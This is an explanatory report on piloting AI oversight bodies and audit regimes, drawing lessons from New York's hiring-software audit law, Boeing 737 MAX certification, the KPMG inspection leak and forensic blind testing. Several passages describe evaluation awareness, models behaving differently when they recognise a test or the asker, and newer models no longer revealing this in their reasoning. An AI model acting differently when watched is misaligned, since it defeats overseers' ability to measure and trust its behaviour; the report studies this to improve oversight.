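# Piloting oversight institutions before trusting them with powerful AI systems

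## What is an AI oversight institution, and what does it mean to pilot one?

An AI oversight institution is a body, or a set of rules and procedures, for checking AI developers or their systems from outside the team being checked. Examples include government testing institutes, audit laws, and arrangements for an outside laboratory to examine a company's newest model. Most are only a few years old. Piloting an oversight institution means running a small, time-limited trial of it, or of one of its procedures, to learn whether the design works.

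A recent case shows why anyone would want to pilot an oversight institution. On 3 December 2026, six US companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledge adds detail to a September accord, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so an auditor could start work a month before those standards exist.

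Frontier AI auditing has only a thin record on which to build a national practice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, as of December 2025, such auditing did not yet exist in the full sense they give the term. (A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at the time; they include models up to a year behind the best.) Since then, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, has examined four companies in February and March 2026, in what its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls a "pilot exercise". METR also lists three outside reviews of work at Anthropic and OpenAI from October and November.

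### A body, a regime or a protocol

"Piloting AI oversight" can mean a trial of three rather different things.

One kind of AI oversight institution is an organisation with staff, a budget and a mandate. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, are government bodies that test companies' models, often before release. Other such organisations are still only ideas. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. It would follow the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices US brokers.

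An audit regime is a set of rules and doesn't need a building or a director. The rules determine which companies are audited, who the auditors are, what standard they apply and what happens after a bad result. Changing any one of these can change the whole regime. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes an Illinois law under which auditors compare companies with their own promises, and a bill in Congress under which auditors would judge whether the largest developers' practices are good enough. A company that promised very little could pass an audit in Illinois and fail one under the bill.

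The testing protocol is the smallest of these. It is the written procedure for one kind of evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The protocol specifies which version of the model the testers get, whether its safeguards are on, how hard they try to draw out its abilities and what they count as success. Many evaluations now test agents, which are AI models set up to carry out a task over many steps using software tools. Testers run agents in a test environment, a computer system designed to be isolated from the outside world.

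Evaluations and audits are easy to confuse. In a third-party audit, someone outside a company examines its practices or claims against a standard. An evaluation, such as a test of whether a model writes working attack code, may supply part of the evidence, but it doesn't require a standard for how the developer ought to behave.

An oversight body may run a regime that relies on protocols, but testing one of these does not test the others. A protocol can work well when its inventors use it and then fail in a regime that lets each company choose its own auditor and set the timetable.

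### Five working parts

Any of these institutions, large or small, needs five things to work: access, measurement, independence, capacity, and the power to act on findings. They are worth considering separately because a failure in one can go unnoticed when the others succeed.

Access means the models, records, staff and premises that an evaluator or auditor may see and use. Brundage and colleagues report that in late 2025 most outside evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as a customer would. They sort audits into four assurance levels, which show how much an audit's findings depend on access. At the lowest level, auditors work for a few weeks and rely heavily on the company's own statements. They can find dangerous capabilities that surface under ordinary tests and glaring gaps between a policy and its paperwork, but not deliberate concealment or a training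 run that the company never mentioned. At the second level, auditors gather direct evidence over months and can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud. Auditors would need the third level to detect most concealment and the fourth to detect determined deception, and Brundage and colleagues consider both out of reach for now.

Giving auditors more documents does not always give them more access. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors mainly need people to talk to.

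Measurement is the step from seeing things to getting the right answer about them. Two numbers describe how well a checker does this. The miss rate is the share of real faults that the checker fails to report, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it reports as faulty. An inspector who finds 15 of 20 real faults and reports 8 of 40 sound cases as faulty has a miss rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The two numbers need to be read together, because an inspector who reports every case as faulty has a miss rate of zero but a false alarm rate of 100%.

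In ordinary service nobody knows how many faults exist, so nobody can work out the checker's miss rate. One way to estimate it is for the organisers of a trial to plant known faults and see whether the checker finds them. Brundage and colleagues suggest a different indicator of audit quality: whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. That seems useful for spotting erratic auditors but weaker as a test of accuracy, because people with the same training can agree and all be wrong.

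AI auditors face a difficulty that bridge inspectors don't, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that somebody is probably testing it. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce found a related problem when it kept the tasks fixed and varied who the model was led to think was asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such sampling doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. This is a good objection to relying on samples alone, but not to taking them.

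Money is the obvious threat to an auditor's independence. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the next contract might. A common benchmark in other industries is that a client threatens independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI could easily stay below such a line, because there are so few companies to audit. Friendships can also threaten independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) concludes that METR is not, partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. The disclosure shows a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that any particular finding was wrong.

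An oversight institution also has to convince suspicious people that it is independent. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing concern about AI risk. An auditor with no financial ties to the companies might still be useless to a government that thinks the auditor belongs to the wrong camp.

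Capacity means enough competent people, with enough time and money. In 2023, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* called for fast-acting oversight institutions but already questioned whether governments could quickly build the expertise to evaluate AI systems. Private auditors have the same problem. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Chiodo's standard is even stricter, holding that a team can't audit any development role that has no counterpart on the team. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level costs $1 million or more. Of the five, capacity is probably the one a small trial tests least well, since one excellent team can cover one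 company.

The last element is the power to act on findings, which ranges from the right to publish a report to the authority to stop a release. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies with the right to publish what they find. Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redaction will be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one. Gyges argues that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. A pilot could run for years without exposing this flaw if the two sides stay on good terms.

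### Pilots, rehearsals, sandboxes and staged rollouts

Computer simulation is the cheapest way to try out a rule. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends simulating the people and companies that a regulation would affect, mainly to find unintended consequences rather than to make predictions. The models are simplified, as the paper acknowledges, and a simulated company can evade a rule only in ways the programmer has allowed for.

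A rehearsal is a pilot in which real inspectors practise on a staged or cooperative case, with no legal consequences. It is good at exposing practical problems, such as a form that makes no sense on site, software that the company's security staff won't allow in, or a job planned for two days that takes nine. It can't show how a company behaves when a bad finding would delay a product. Other pilots are more realistic. METR's exercise, for example, produced findings about actual companies and their most capable internal models. But the four companies had chosen to take part, and a company with something to hide might have declined.

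A regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which firms try products under relaxed or guided rules, has another purpose. (Engineers use "sandbox" in a different sense, for a sealed-off computer system.) *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (2026) reviews research that presents sandboxes mainly as a way to allow controlled experiments and reduce legal uncertainty, and also as a chance for regulators to refine their own practice. A sandbox can show where existing rules don't fit a new product. But it is a poor test of whether the supervisor would catch a firm that breaks the rules, because firms that apply for friendly supervision have a strong incentive to comply.

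A staged rollout brings a real institution or duty into force in steps, by date, scope or degree of authority. The trial period is then over, at least in law, and companies face real consequences, so evasion and lawsuits start to appear and mistakes do real damage. How much can be learned from a staged rollout depends a great deal on gates, which are conditions fixed in advance that must hold before an institution's scope or authority grows. A gate might require, for instance, that auditors find a stated share of planted faults. Without gates, the rollout moves ahead on schedule whether or not the earlier steps worked. The White House dates work this way, since the January deadline arrives regardless of what the auditors hired in December have managed to do.

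A pilot could also start in a narrow field. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposed that governments license private regulators, and suggested a prototype confined to commercial drones. It favoured creating a new overseer over using the existing aviation agency, citing the agency's discouraging record of oversight. Such a prototype would test all the parts of the system together, in a field small enough that mistakes could be fixed. It is harder to say how far its lessons would apply to general-purpose models.

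### Testing the product and testing its overseer

Most writing about "AI pilots" concerns products. Miller (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Sandboxing, Piloting and Policy Experimentation with AI*, collects ten interviews for the United Nations, on subjects that include digital currencies, an electricity trading platform in Kazakhstan and software to help officials respond to allegations of child abuse. One use of the sandbox for the child abuse software is to study how often the tool flags a safe family (a false positive) or misses a child in danger (a false negative). A trial can answer that question without testing whether a supervising agency would notice if the tool were bad.

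When an AI model passes an outside evaluation, the result reflects well on the evaluators only if there is some independent reason to think the model deserved to pass. Suppose a city tries out a new restaurant inspector on twelve kitchens, and all twelve pass. Even if the kitchens were clean, the city has learned almost nothing about the inspector, who might have passed twelve filthy ones too. To test the inspector, someone has to know the state of the kitchens beforehand, without telling the inspector.

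Proposals to experiment on overseers date back to at least 2021. That year *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards of honesty in AI systems, called for early experiments with certifying and adjudicating institutions, to find out how hard they are to set up and how reliable their evaluations can be. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggested that society audit high-stakes AI decisions before acting on them, and also "red team" the audits by having people deliberately try to defeat them. Brundage and colleagues want pilots of the higher assurance levels, and an "auditor of auditors" that could have a separate team repeat an audit with equivalent access. Miles Brundage, their paper's first author, belongs to AVERI, a think tank for frontier AI auditing, and in *The Launch of AVERI* he describes the aim of its planned audit pilots as going "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

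### The cases a small trial leaves out

An overseer's worst errors come in rare, high-stakes cases, and a small pilot will usually contain no such cases. If one case in a hundred has a serious fault and a pilot covers twenty cases picked at random, the chance that it includes no serious fault is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. The pilot would need around 300 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one serious fault. METR's exercise had four participants, and the White House accord has six signatories.

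Planted faults help because the organisers can add as many as they have time to make. But an overseer that finds all ten of ten planted faults could still, at 95% confidence, have a miss rate as high as 26%. The organisers can also plant only faults that somebody has thought of. The cases that matter most may involve a company that is hiding something, or a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test. A trial that runs on volunteers and goodwill is unlikely to include such a company and will struggle to imitate such a model.

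## Which design flaws came to light only after an oversight regime was in force?

Investigators have documented in detail how three American oversight regimes failed: New York City's law on hiring software, the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, and the inspection of accounting firms that audit public companies. Only the New York law deals with AI, and it was new. Aviation and accounting already had established regulators, so inexperience can't fully explain the failures.

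### New York's audits of hiring software

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers in New York City that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year they must hire and pay an independent auditor to check the tool for bias, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

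The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is the share of its members that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group with the highest share. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US discrimination law has a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it posts the ratio.

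The law's biggest flaw is its scope. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. So two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Employers make this judgement themselves, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way to challenge it.

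In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. The search and a follow-up survey of the employers turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 14 of the 267 employers with New York vacancies at the time had posted an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

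The 95% of employers with no posted audit didn't necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law. The sample also leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may look different. The main problem, which would affect any sample, is that nobody knows how many employers the law covers, so the share that obey it can't be calculated.

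The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Withholding a bad audit would make financial sense. The city can fine an employer at most $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year, while posting a low ratio could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case.

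Some of this was foreseeable. Before the City Council passed the bill by 38 votes to 4 in November 2021, a critic had complained that late changes had weakened it until it required little beyond existing civil rights law (Fortune, 2021). SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, also reports that the drafters changed the law's scope at a late stage. After the vote, the city took about 20 months to bring the law into force, with two postponements and two rounds of public comment. Public comments are better at revealing what people object to than how an employer's lawyers will interpret a definition once an exemption would save money.

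The city could have found this flaw with a small trial. It could have identified a few dozen employers known to use hiring software, perhaps through the companies that sell it, and asked each whether the draft definition covered its tool. If most had said no, the city would have known that the definition was too easy to escape. Wright and colleagues saw the pattern in only 26 replies, although they didn't know which of the 26 used the software.

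The same trial could have included a few complete audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers usually lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can normally inspect the vendor's training data. The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. As a result, the published audits omit a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups. Testing the method on real data from five or six employers would have revealed these omissions.

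### A complaint line that nobody had tested

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. It received two about hiring tools from July 2023 to June 2025, according to Hoodline (2026). So few complaints might mean that employers were complying, and the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, tested the city's 311 hotline by having staff call and try to complain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these test calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

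Three test calls would very likely have exposed this flaw. If three quarters of calls are misrouted, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the three will be (1 − 0.25<sup>3</sup>). But a working hotline wouldn't have produced many more complaints by itself, because applicants seldom know whether software screened them or whether the law covers that software.

The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. If all 17 are real and include the one the department found, the department missed 16 of 17, or 94%. The department has declined to investigate them all fully, so the true figure may never be known.

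The department's staff had a workbook for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but they made little use of either. They also started from lists of companies that had already published an audit, so they couldn't catch an employer that had ignored the law.

It was unclear whether the department could open an investigation without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's staff concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. If officials had rehearsed opening an investigation without a complaint, the city's lawyers would have had to settle the question early.

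The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not agree to research why it receives so few complaints, even though it had never tested whether its intake system was picking them up (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). The department may still become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new data analysis division and a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (New York City Council, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026), more than four years after it voted to regulate them.

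### Boeing's work for its own regulator

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft design, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that it is safe. Employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. For many years the FAA appointed individual engineers at manufacturers as its representatives. Later it began to authorise whole companies, whose managers organised the work and supervised the people doing it. At Boeing, the airliner division's vice president for safety, security and compliance was in charge of this delegated work. The arrangement is attractive because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA doesn't need to hire its own expert on every part. But it also makes the FAA depend on the company for much of what it knows.

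The 737 MAX was the twelfth version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its new, larger engines made it less stable in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS by mistake. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

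The fullest account of what went wrong with the oversight is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Over 18 months, the committee's investigators obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records, conducted two dozen official interviews and heard from numerous whistleblowers. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, they concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots in several instances and had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots. They also described the FAA's oversight of MCAS as fragmented.

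The investigators blamed Boeing, but they also called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and attributed this to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to police. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee dismissed it as partisan. Capture is also hard to prove, because it is a judgement about motives and habits. But Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. If that is right, the regulator could follow its own procedure and still approve an aircraft that crashed twice in less than five months, in very similar circumstances.

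A trial of delegation might have exposed the gaps in the FAA's information. The FAA could have taken a system that Boeing's delegates had already approved and asked a separate team to repeat the safety assessment, with full access to Boeing's engineers and internal test results. The team could then have listed every important fact missing from the FAA's own files. A few Boeing engineers could also, by agreement, have left a known hazard out of a practice submission to see whether the FAA's staff asked about it.

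The FAA would have learned much less from a friendly exercise of this kind about how delegation works when reporting a problem could delay an aircraft. According to the House investigators, "schedule pressure was visible to all Boeing employees" on the MAX programme. Nobody is waiting for the aircraft in a rehearsal, so delegation might well have passed, which would have given the FAA a good reason to delegate more.

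Surveys are another way to look for pressure. The committee's chapter on production pressure discusses a 2016 survey about undue influence, carried out before the FAA certified the MAX. Such a survey is inexpensive and can be repeated every year, so it suits a problem that comes and goes with the volume of orders better than a pilot does. It is useful only if someone with authority acts on the answers.

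### The leaked inspection lists

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit US public companies. Its inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits and keep the selection secret until they notify the firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement order from the US securities regulator, describes how KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, obtained the selections in advance. KPMG admitted the facts.

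In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits (46%), up from 34% a year earlier. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB team that inspected it. Sweet brought the secret list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year and the criteria for choosing them. Sweet testified that a senior partner's advice in the first days of the new job was to "remember where [your] paycheck came from".

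The 2015 list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked most of the audit files against editing. In March 2016 a PCAOB inspector who had just missed out on a promotion phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the next list, which named 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its audit reports on these clients, but it could still edit the files because professional standards gave it 45 days to finish assembling them. A small group went through the papers for seven of the banks and suggested revisions. They told colleagues that this was routine work covering all 35 banks in an internal monitoring programme.

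The leaked list worked very well for KPMG. The firm had previously been criticized for how it audited banks' allowances for bad loans, but in 2016 the inspectors had no comments on the subject. They even singled out two of the bank audits as so good that the PCAOB wanted to learn from them. One of the partners involved began to worry that, without another leaked list, the deficiencies would return the following year and be hard to explain.

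The PCAOB learned of the scheme only because KPMG reported it. In February 2017 the same inspector leaked a list of 47 audits, and Sweet warned some of the partners responsible for them. One became suspicious, and her concerns reached KPMG's management. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the head of KPMG's audit practice had learned of an earlier leak in March 2016 and initially did nothing. The PCAOB later fined him $100,000 (PCAOB, 2022), and KPMG paid $50 million (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019).

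After the discovery, the PCAOB inspected ten other KPMG bank audits to replace the compromised ones, and six were deficient in their treatment of bad loans. The difference between the two groups is large, though its exact size is unreliable because the replacements weren't a random sample. The PCAOB could have made a comparison like this every year by choosing a few extra audits at the last minute and keeping them off the main list.

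A short pilot of the PCAOB's inspections would almost certainly have missed the leak. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, and Sweet left with the documents in 2015. The scheme depended on inspectors who wanted jobs at the firm they inspected and on one who was angry with his employer, and these motives take years to develop. However, a pilot could have limited the damage. Anyone who had read the rules and asked what a firm could do with a stolen list would probably have noticed that the firm had 45 days in which it could still revise its files. KPMG now locks its files within two business days of issuing a report.

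The SEC also found an even simpler flaw in KPMG's internal training exams. The link to each exam contained the pass mark, and staff discovered they could lower it by editing the link. Some passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct. A tester told to cheat might have found this in an afternoon.

### Which flaws a trial could have caught

The table sorts the main flaws by the five working parts of an oversight institution. The last column is a judgement about a trial lasting a few weeks or months.

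| Flaw | Working part | Would a modest trial have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| New York employers decide whether the law covers them | Access | Probably, if the organisers knew who used the tools |
| Employers can keep a bad audit to themselves | Access | Unlikely, since a trial audit carries little legal risk |
| The hotline loses complaints | Capacity | Almost certainly |
| City reviewers overlook apparent violations | Measurement | Probably, if a second team repeated the reviews |
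| A bad impact ratio has no consequence under the law | Power to act | No trial needed, as the text of the law makes it plain |
| Boeing withholds information from the FAA | Access | Perhaps, if a separate team looked for what was missing |
| The FAA grows too close to Boeing | Independence | Unlikely |
| Delivery dates put pressure on Boeing's staff | Independence | Unlikely |
| PCAOB inspectors leak to a firm where they want to work | Independence | Unlikely |
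| KPMG can revise its files after issuing a report | Measurement | Probably, if someone tried to cheat |

Some of these flaws fit under more than one heading. The lost complaints, for example, are partly a failure of access, because the evidence never reached the people who needed it. The table lists them under capacity because the department was entitled to the complaints but had no working way to receive them.

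Once a flaw is known, it is easy to invent a trial that would have found it. This is a serious objection to some of the answers in the table, especially the one about KPMG's files, because the 45-day window may have looked like harmless housekeeping until someone abused it. The objection is much weaker for the New York examples, because calling a new complaint line and asking employers whether they think a law applies to them are obvious things to do.

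The flaws that a modest trial would probably have caught were present from the first day and didn't depend on anyone being under pressure. The hotline lost complaints whether or not an employer had something to hide. The independence failures, by contrast, appeared only after time had passed, money was at stake, or both. A three-month pilot can't reproduce the position of an FAA official who has worked with the same Boeing managers for ten years. Commercial pressure is somewhat easier to include, because a regulator can run a trial on a real product with a real delivery date. But a company that takes part voluntarily can withdraw as the date approaches, just when the trial would start to be informative.

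## How must a trial be built if it is to expose a flaw?

Crime laboratories have tested their own examiners for decades, and the organisers of an AI audit trial could easily repeat their mistakes. Firearms examiners compare the marks on fired bullets to judge whether they came from the same gun. They generally get 1% or fewer of the answers wrong on the commercial tests their laboratories buy. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, point out that these tests are usually easy for a competent examiner to pass, and the president of the company that sells them has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. On one such test in 2023, examiners wrongly declared a match in 19% of their answers about the difficult bullets.

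An AI audit trial would face similar pressure. The sponsoring agency, the auditors and the audited company would usually all want it to go well, so the organisers have to build in ways for it to go badly.

### Stating the job and listing the failures

The organisers should first write down what the institution is supposed to detect or prevent, precisely enough that someone could show it had failed. Suppose a government wants to try out auditors who will check whether AI companies report dangerous behaviour by their models. The organisers could require the auditors to find, within four weeks, at least nine in ten of the serious incidents that a company left out of its reports. "Improving transparency" would be too vague a goal, because no result would clearly count as failure.

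The aim also determines how big the trial has to be. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* warns against using a generic sample size. Researchers often cite a rule of 12 participants per group, but that rule is for estimating how much results vary. Twelve may be far too few to reveal a flaw.

The next step is to list the ways the auditors could miss an incident. They might never see the log that records it, or see it and not realise that it was serious. The company's staff might talk them out of a finding. They might also report it to an official who has no power to respond. A trial that gives auditors complete records tests whether they recognise an incident, but not whether they would have obtained the records. Former employees of AI companies would be good people to ask, since they know where an incident could be overlooked or hidden.

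### Choosing cases with known answers

The organisers need cases whose answers they know. If a few senior people at the company agree, the organisers could add an invented incident to the company's logs and leave it out of its reports. They also need cases in which nothing is wrong, to calculate a false alarm rate.

The auditors shouldn't know how many of the cases are faulty. In the 2023 firearms test, none of the four questioned bullets came from the gun they were compared with, but some examiners assumed that at least one had to match and made their best guess.

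The cases should also vary in difficulty. One of the four bullets came from a different type of gun, and 98% of examiners ruled it out. A question that nearly everyone gets right can identify a hopeless examiner but can't separate a good one from an average one. The error rate in a trial also doesn't predict the rate in service unless the cases are about as hard as real ones, which is one of several reasons trial results may not carry over.

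Organisers who don't know the true answer sometimes treat the most common answer as correct. In the firearms test, nearly half the answers about the three difficult bullets were "inconclusive", and the testing company accepted these partly because so many examiners gave them. This standard, like agreement between auditors, can't reveal a mistake that most examiners share.

Planted faults need checking too. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center slips invented cases into its ordinary work, aiming for about 5% of cases. Its quality staff once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. Another time they submitted a cigarette with too little PCP to detect. If supervisors hadn't looked into the unexpected results, they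 might have blamed analysts who had done nothing wrong.

### Keeping the checkers in the dark

People may work differently when they know someone is testing them. Hundl and colleagues cite a national study from 1977 in which laboratories received both declared test samples and samples disguised as routine work. The laboratories had more misses and more false alarms on the disguised samples.

Disguising a test case well takes effort. Houston's analysts completed 901 invented cases between September 2015 and the end of 2018 and recognised 51 of them. Some had forms with handwriting too neat for a police officer. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner became suspicious because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. The quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hands, and police officers let them submit requests under the officers'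 names. Analysts get a Starbucks gift card for spotting an invented case and pay a dollar for a wrong guess. The reward helps the staff learn which disguises fail, but it also makes analysts more alert to tests.

AI auditors would have similar clues. A real incident at a company usually leaves a trail of worried messages and meetings, so a lone entry in a log would look odd.

If hiding the trial is impractical, the organisers can still hide the answers. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, a large test of firearms examiners, the participants knew they were in a study. The researchers thought concealing it would have been almost impossible to organise. But the staff who communicated with the examiners knew nothing about the specimens, so they couldn't give anything away. This arrangement would suit a trial with four or six AI companies, because everyone could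 know about the trial without knowing which records were false.

### Fixing the meaning of failure in advance

In the 2023 firearms test, the error rate depended heavily on the scoring rule. Examiners gave 840 answers about the three difficult bullets and wrongly declared a match in 161 of them, or 19%. If "inconclusive" answers are left out, the error rate rises to 37%. If every answer except the true one counts as an error, including "inconclusive", the rate is 68%. Each of these rules is defensible, so the organisers have to choose one before they see the results.

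An auditor who says the company didn't provide enough information to judge is giving the equivalent of an "inconclusive" result. That may be an honest and useful answer, but the organisers should decide beforehand whether it counts as a miss, how to treat a case that an auditor recognises as planted, and how late a finding can arrive. If a company withdraws or hands over its records late, that should normally count as a failure of the regime, because the trial is also testing access.

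Another temptation is to add cases when early results are disappointing, or to merge the pilot's results with later ones because the total looks better. *A tutorial on pilot studies* recommends planning any merger beforehand, partly to prevent opportunism. A simple safeguard is to give a dated copy of the rules to someone outside the trial.

A narrow definition of failure can hide mistakes, as Houston's results show. Hundl and colleagues report that analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, but a drugs case counted as satisfactory if the analyst named the expected substance, whatever else went wrong. In one of the 901 cases, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination, and in another, an analyst captured only part of some text messages. The laboratory changed its procedures after both mistakes.

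Someone other than the checkers and their managers should do the scoring. Houston's quality division is separate from the laboratory sections and reports to senior management. But the firearms section's own managers make the test bullets and decide whether the examiners' results are satisfactory. An AI agency that wrote the test cases, trained the auditors and marked their answers would have the same conflict of interest.

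The organisers should also publish the failures. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020) does this for a field experiment with outside scientific review of US patent applications. Patent examiners searched the scientific literature more and were less likely to grant an application at first, but the effects were much weaker and the costs much higher than earlier work had suggested. It helps to publish individual answers as well as totals, because other people can then rescore the test, as they can with the firearms testing company's 2023 test. Planted cases can't be reused once they are published, so the organisers would need to make new ones each time.

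### What each design isolates

Planted faults measure the miss rate directly, but they take a lot of work. Other designs answer narrower questions, often more cheaply.

In blind re-checking, a second checker examines the same evidence without seeing the first one's conclusion. Because the evidence is identical, any disagreement comes from judgement. In the only study of second checks in firearms work, cited by Scurich and Albright, the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's answer. The study used real cases in which nobody knew the truth, so it couldn't show which examiner was right.

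Agreement between two blind checkers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, studied 72 examiners who had wrongly ruled out 8.8% of the matching prints they compared. If the examiners' errors were independent, a second examiner would repeat about 8.8% of the first one's misses, but the actual figure was about 19%. Two examiners in a row would therefore miss about 1.7% of matching prints, instead of the 0.8% expected if their errors were independent.

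Assigning two teams to the same case tests more of the process. *Government Under Review* (Ho and Elias, 2016) reports on a trial in King County, which includes Seattle, where pairs of food inspectors visited restaurants together and scored them separately. They saw identical conditions but disagreed nearly 60% of the time. Two audit teams would have even more room to differ if each chose which documents to request and which employees to interview. The organisers could compare the teams' requests to see what each had failed to ask for.

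Random assignment isolates the effect of a change in the rules. A trial in King County randomly assigned half of the inspectors to work in pairs one day a week for 16 weeks. If the trial had relied on volunteers, the most motivated inspectors might have signed up and made the scheme look better than it was. Stanford Lawyer reports that the paired inspectors cited more violations and became more consistent.

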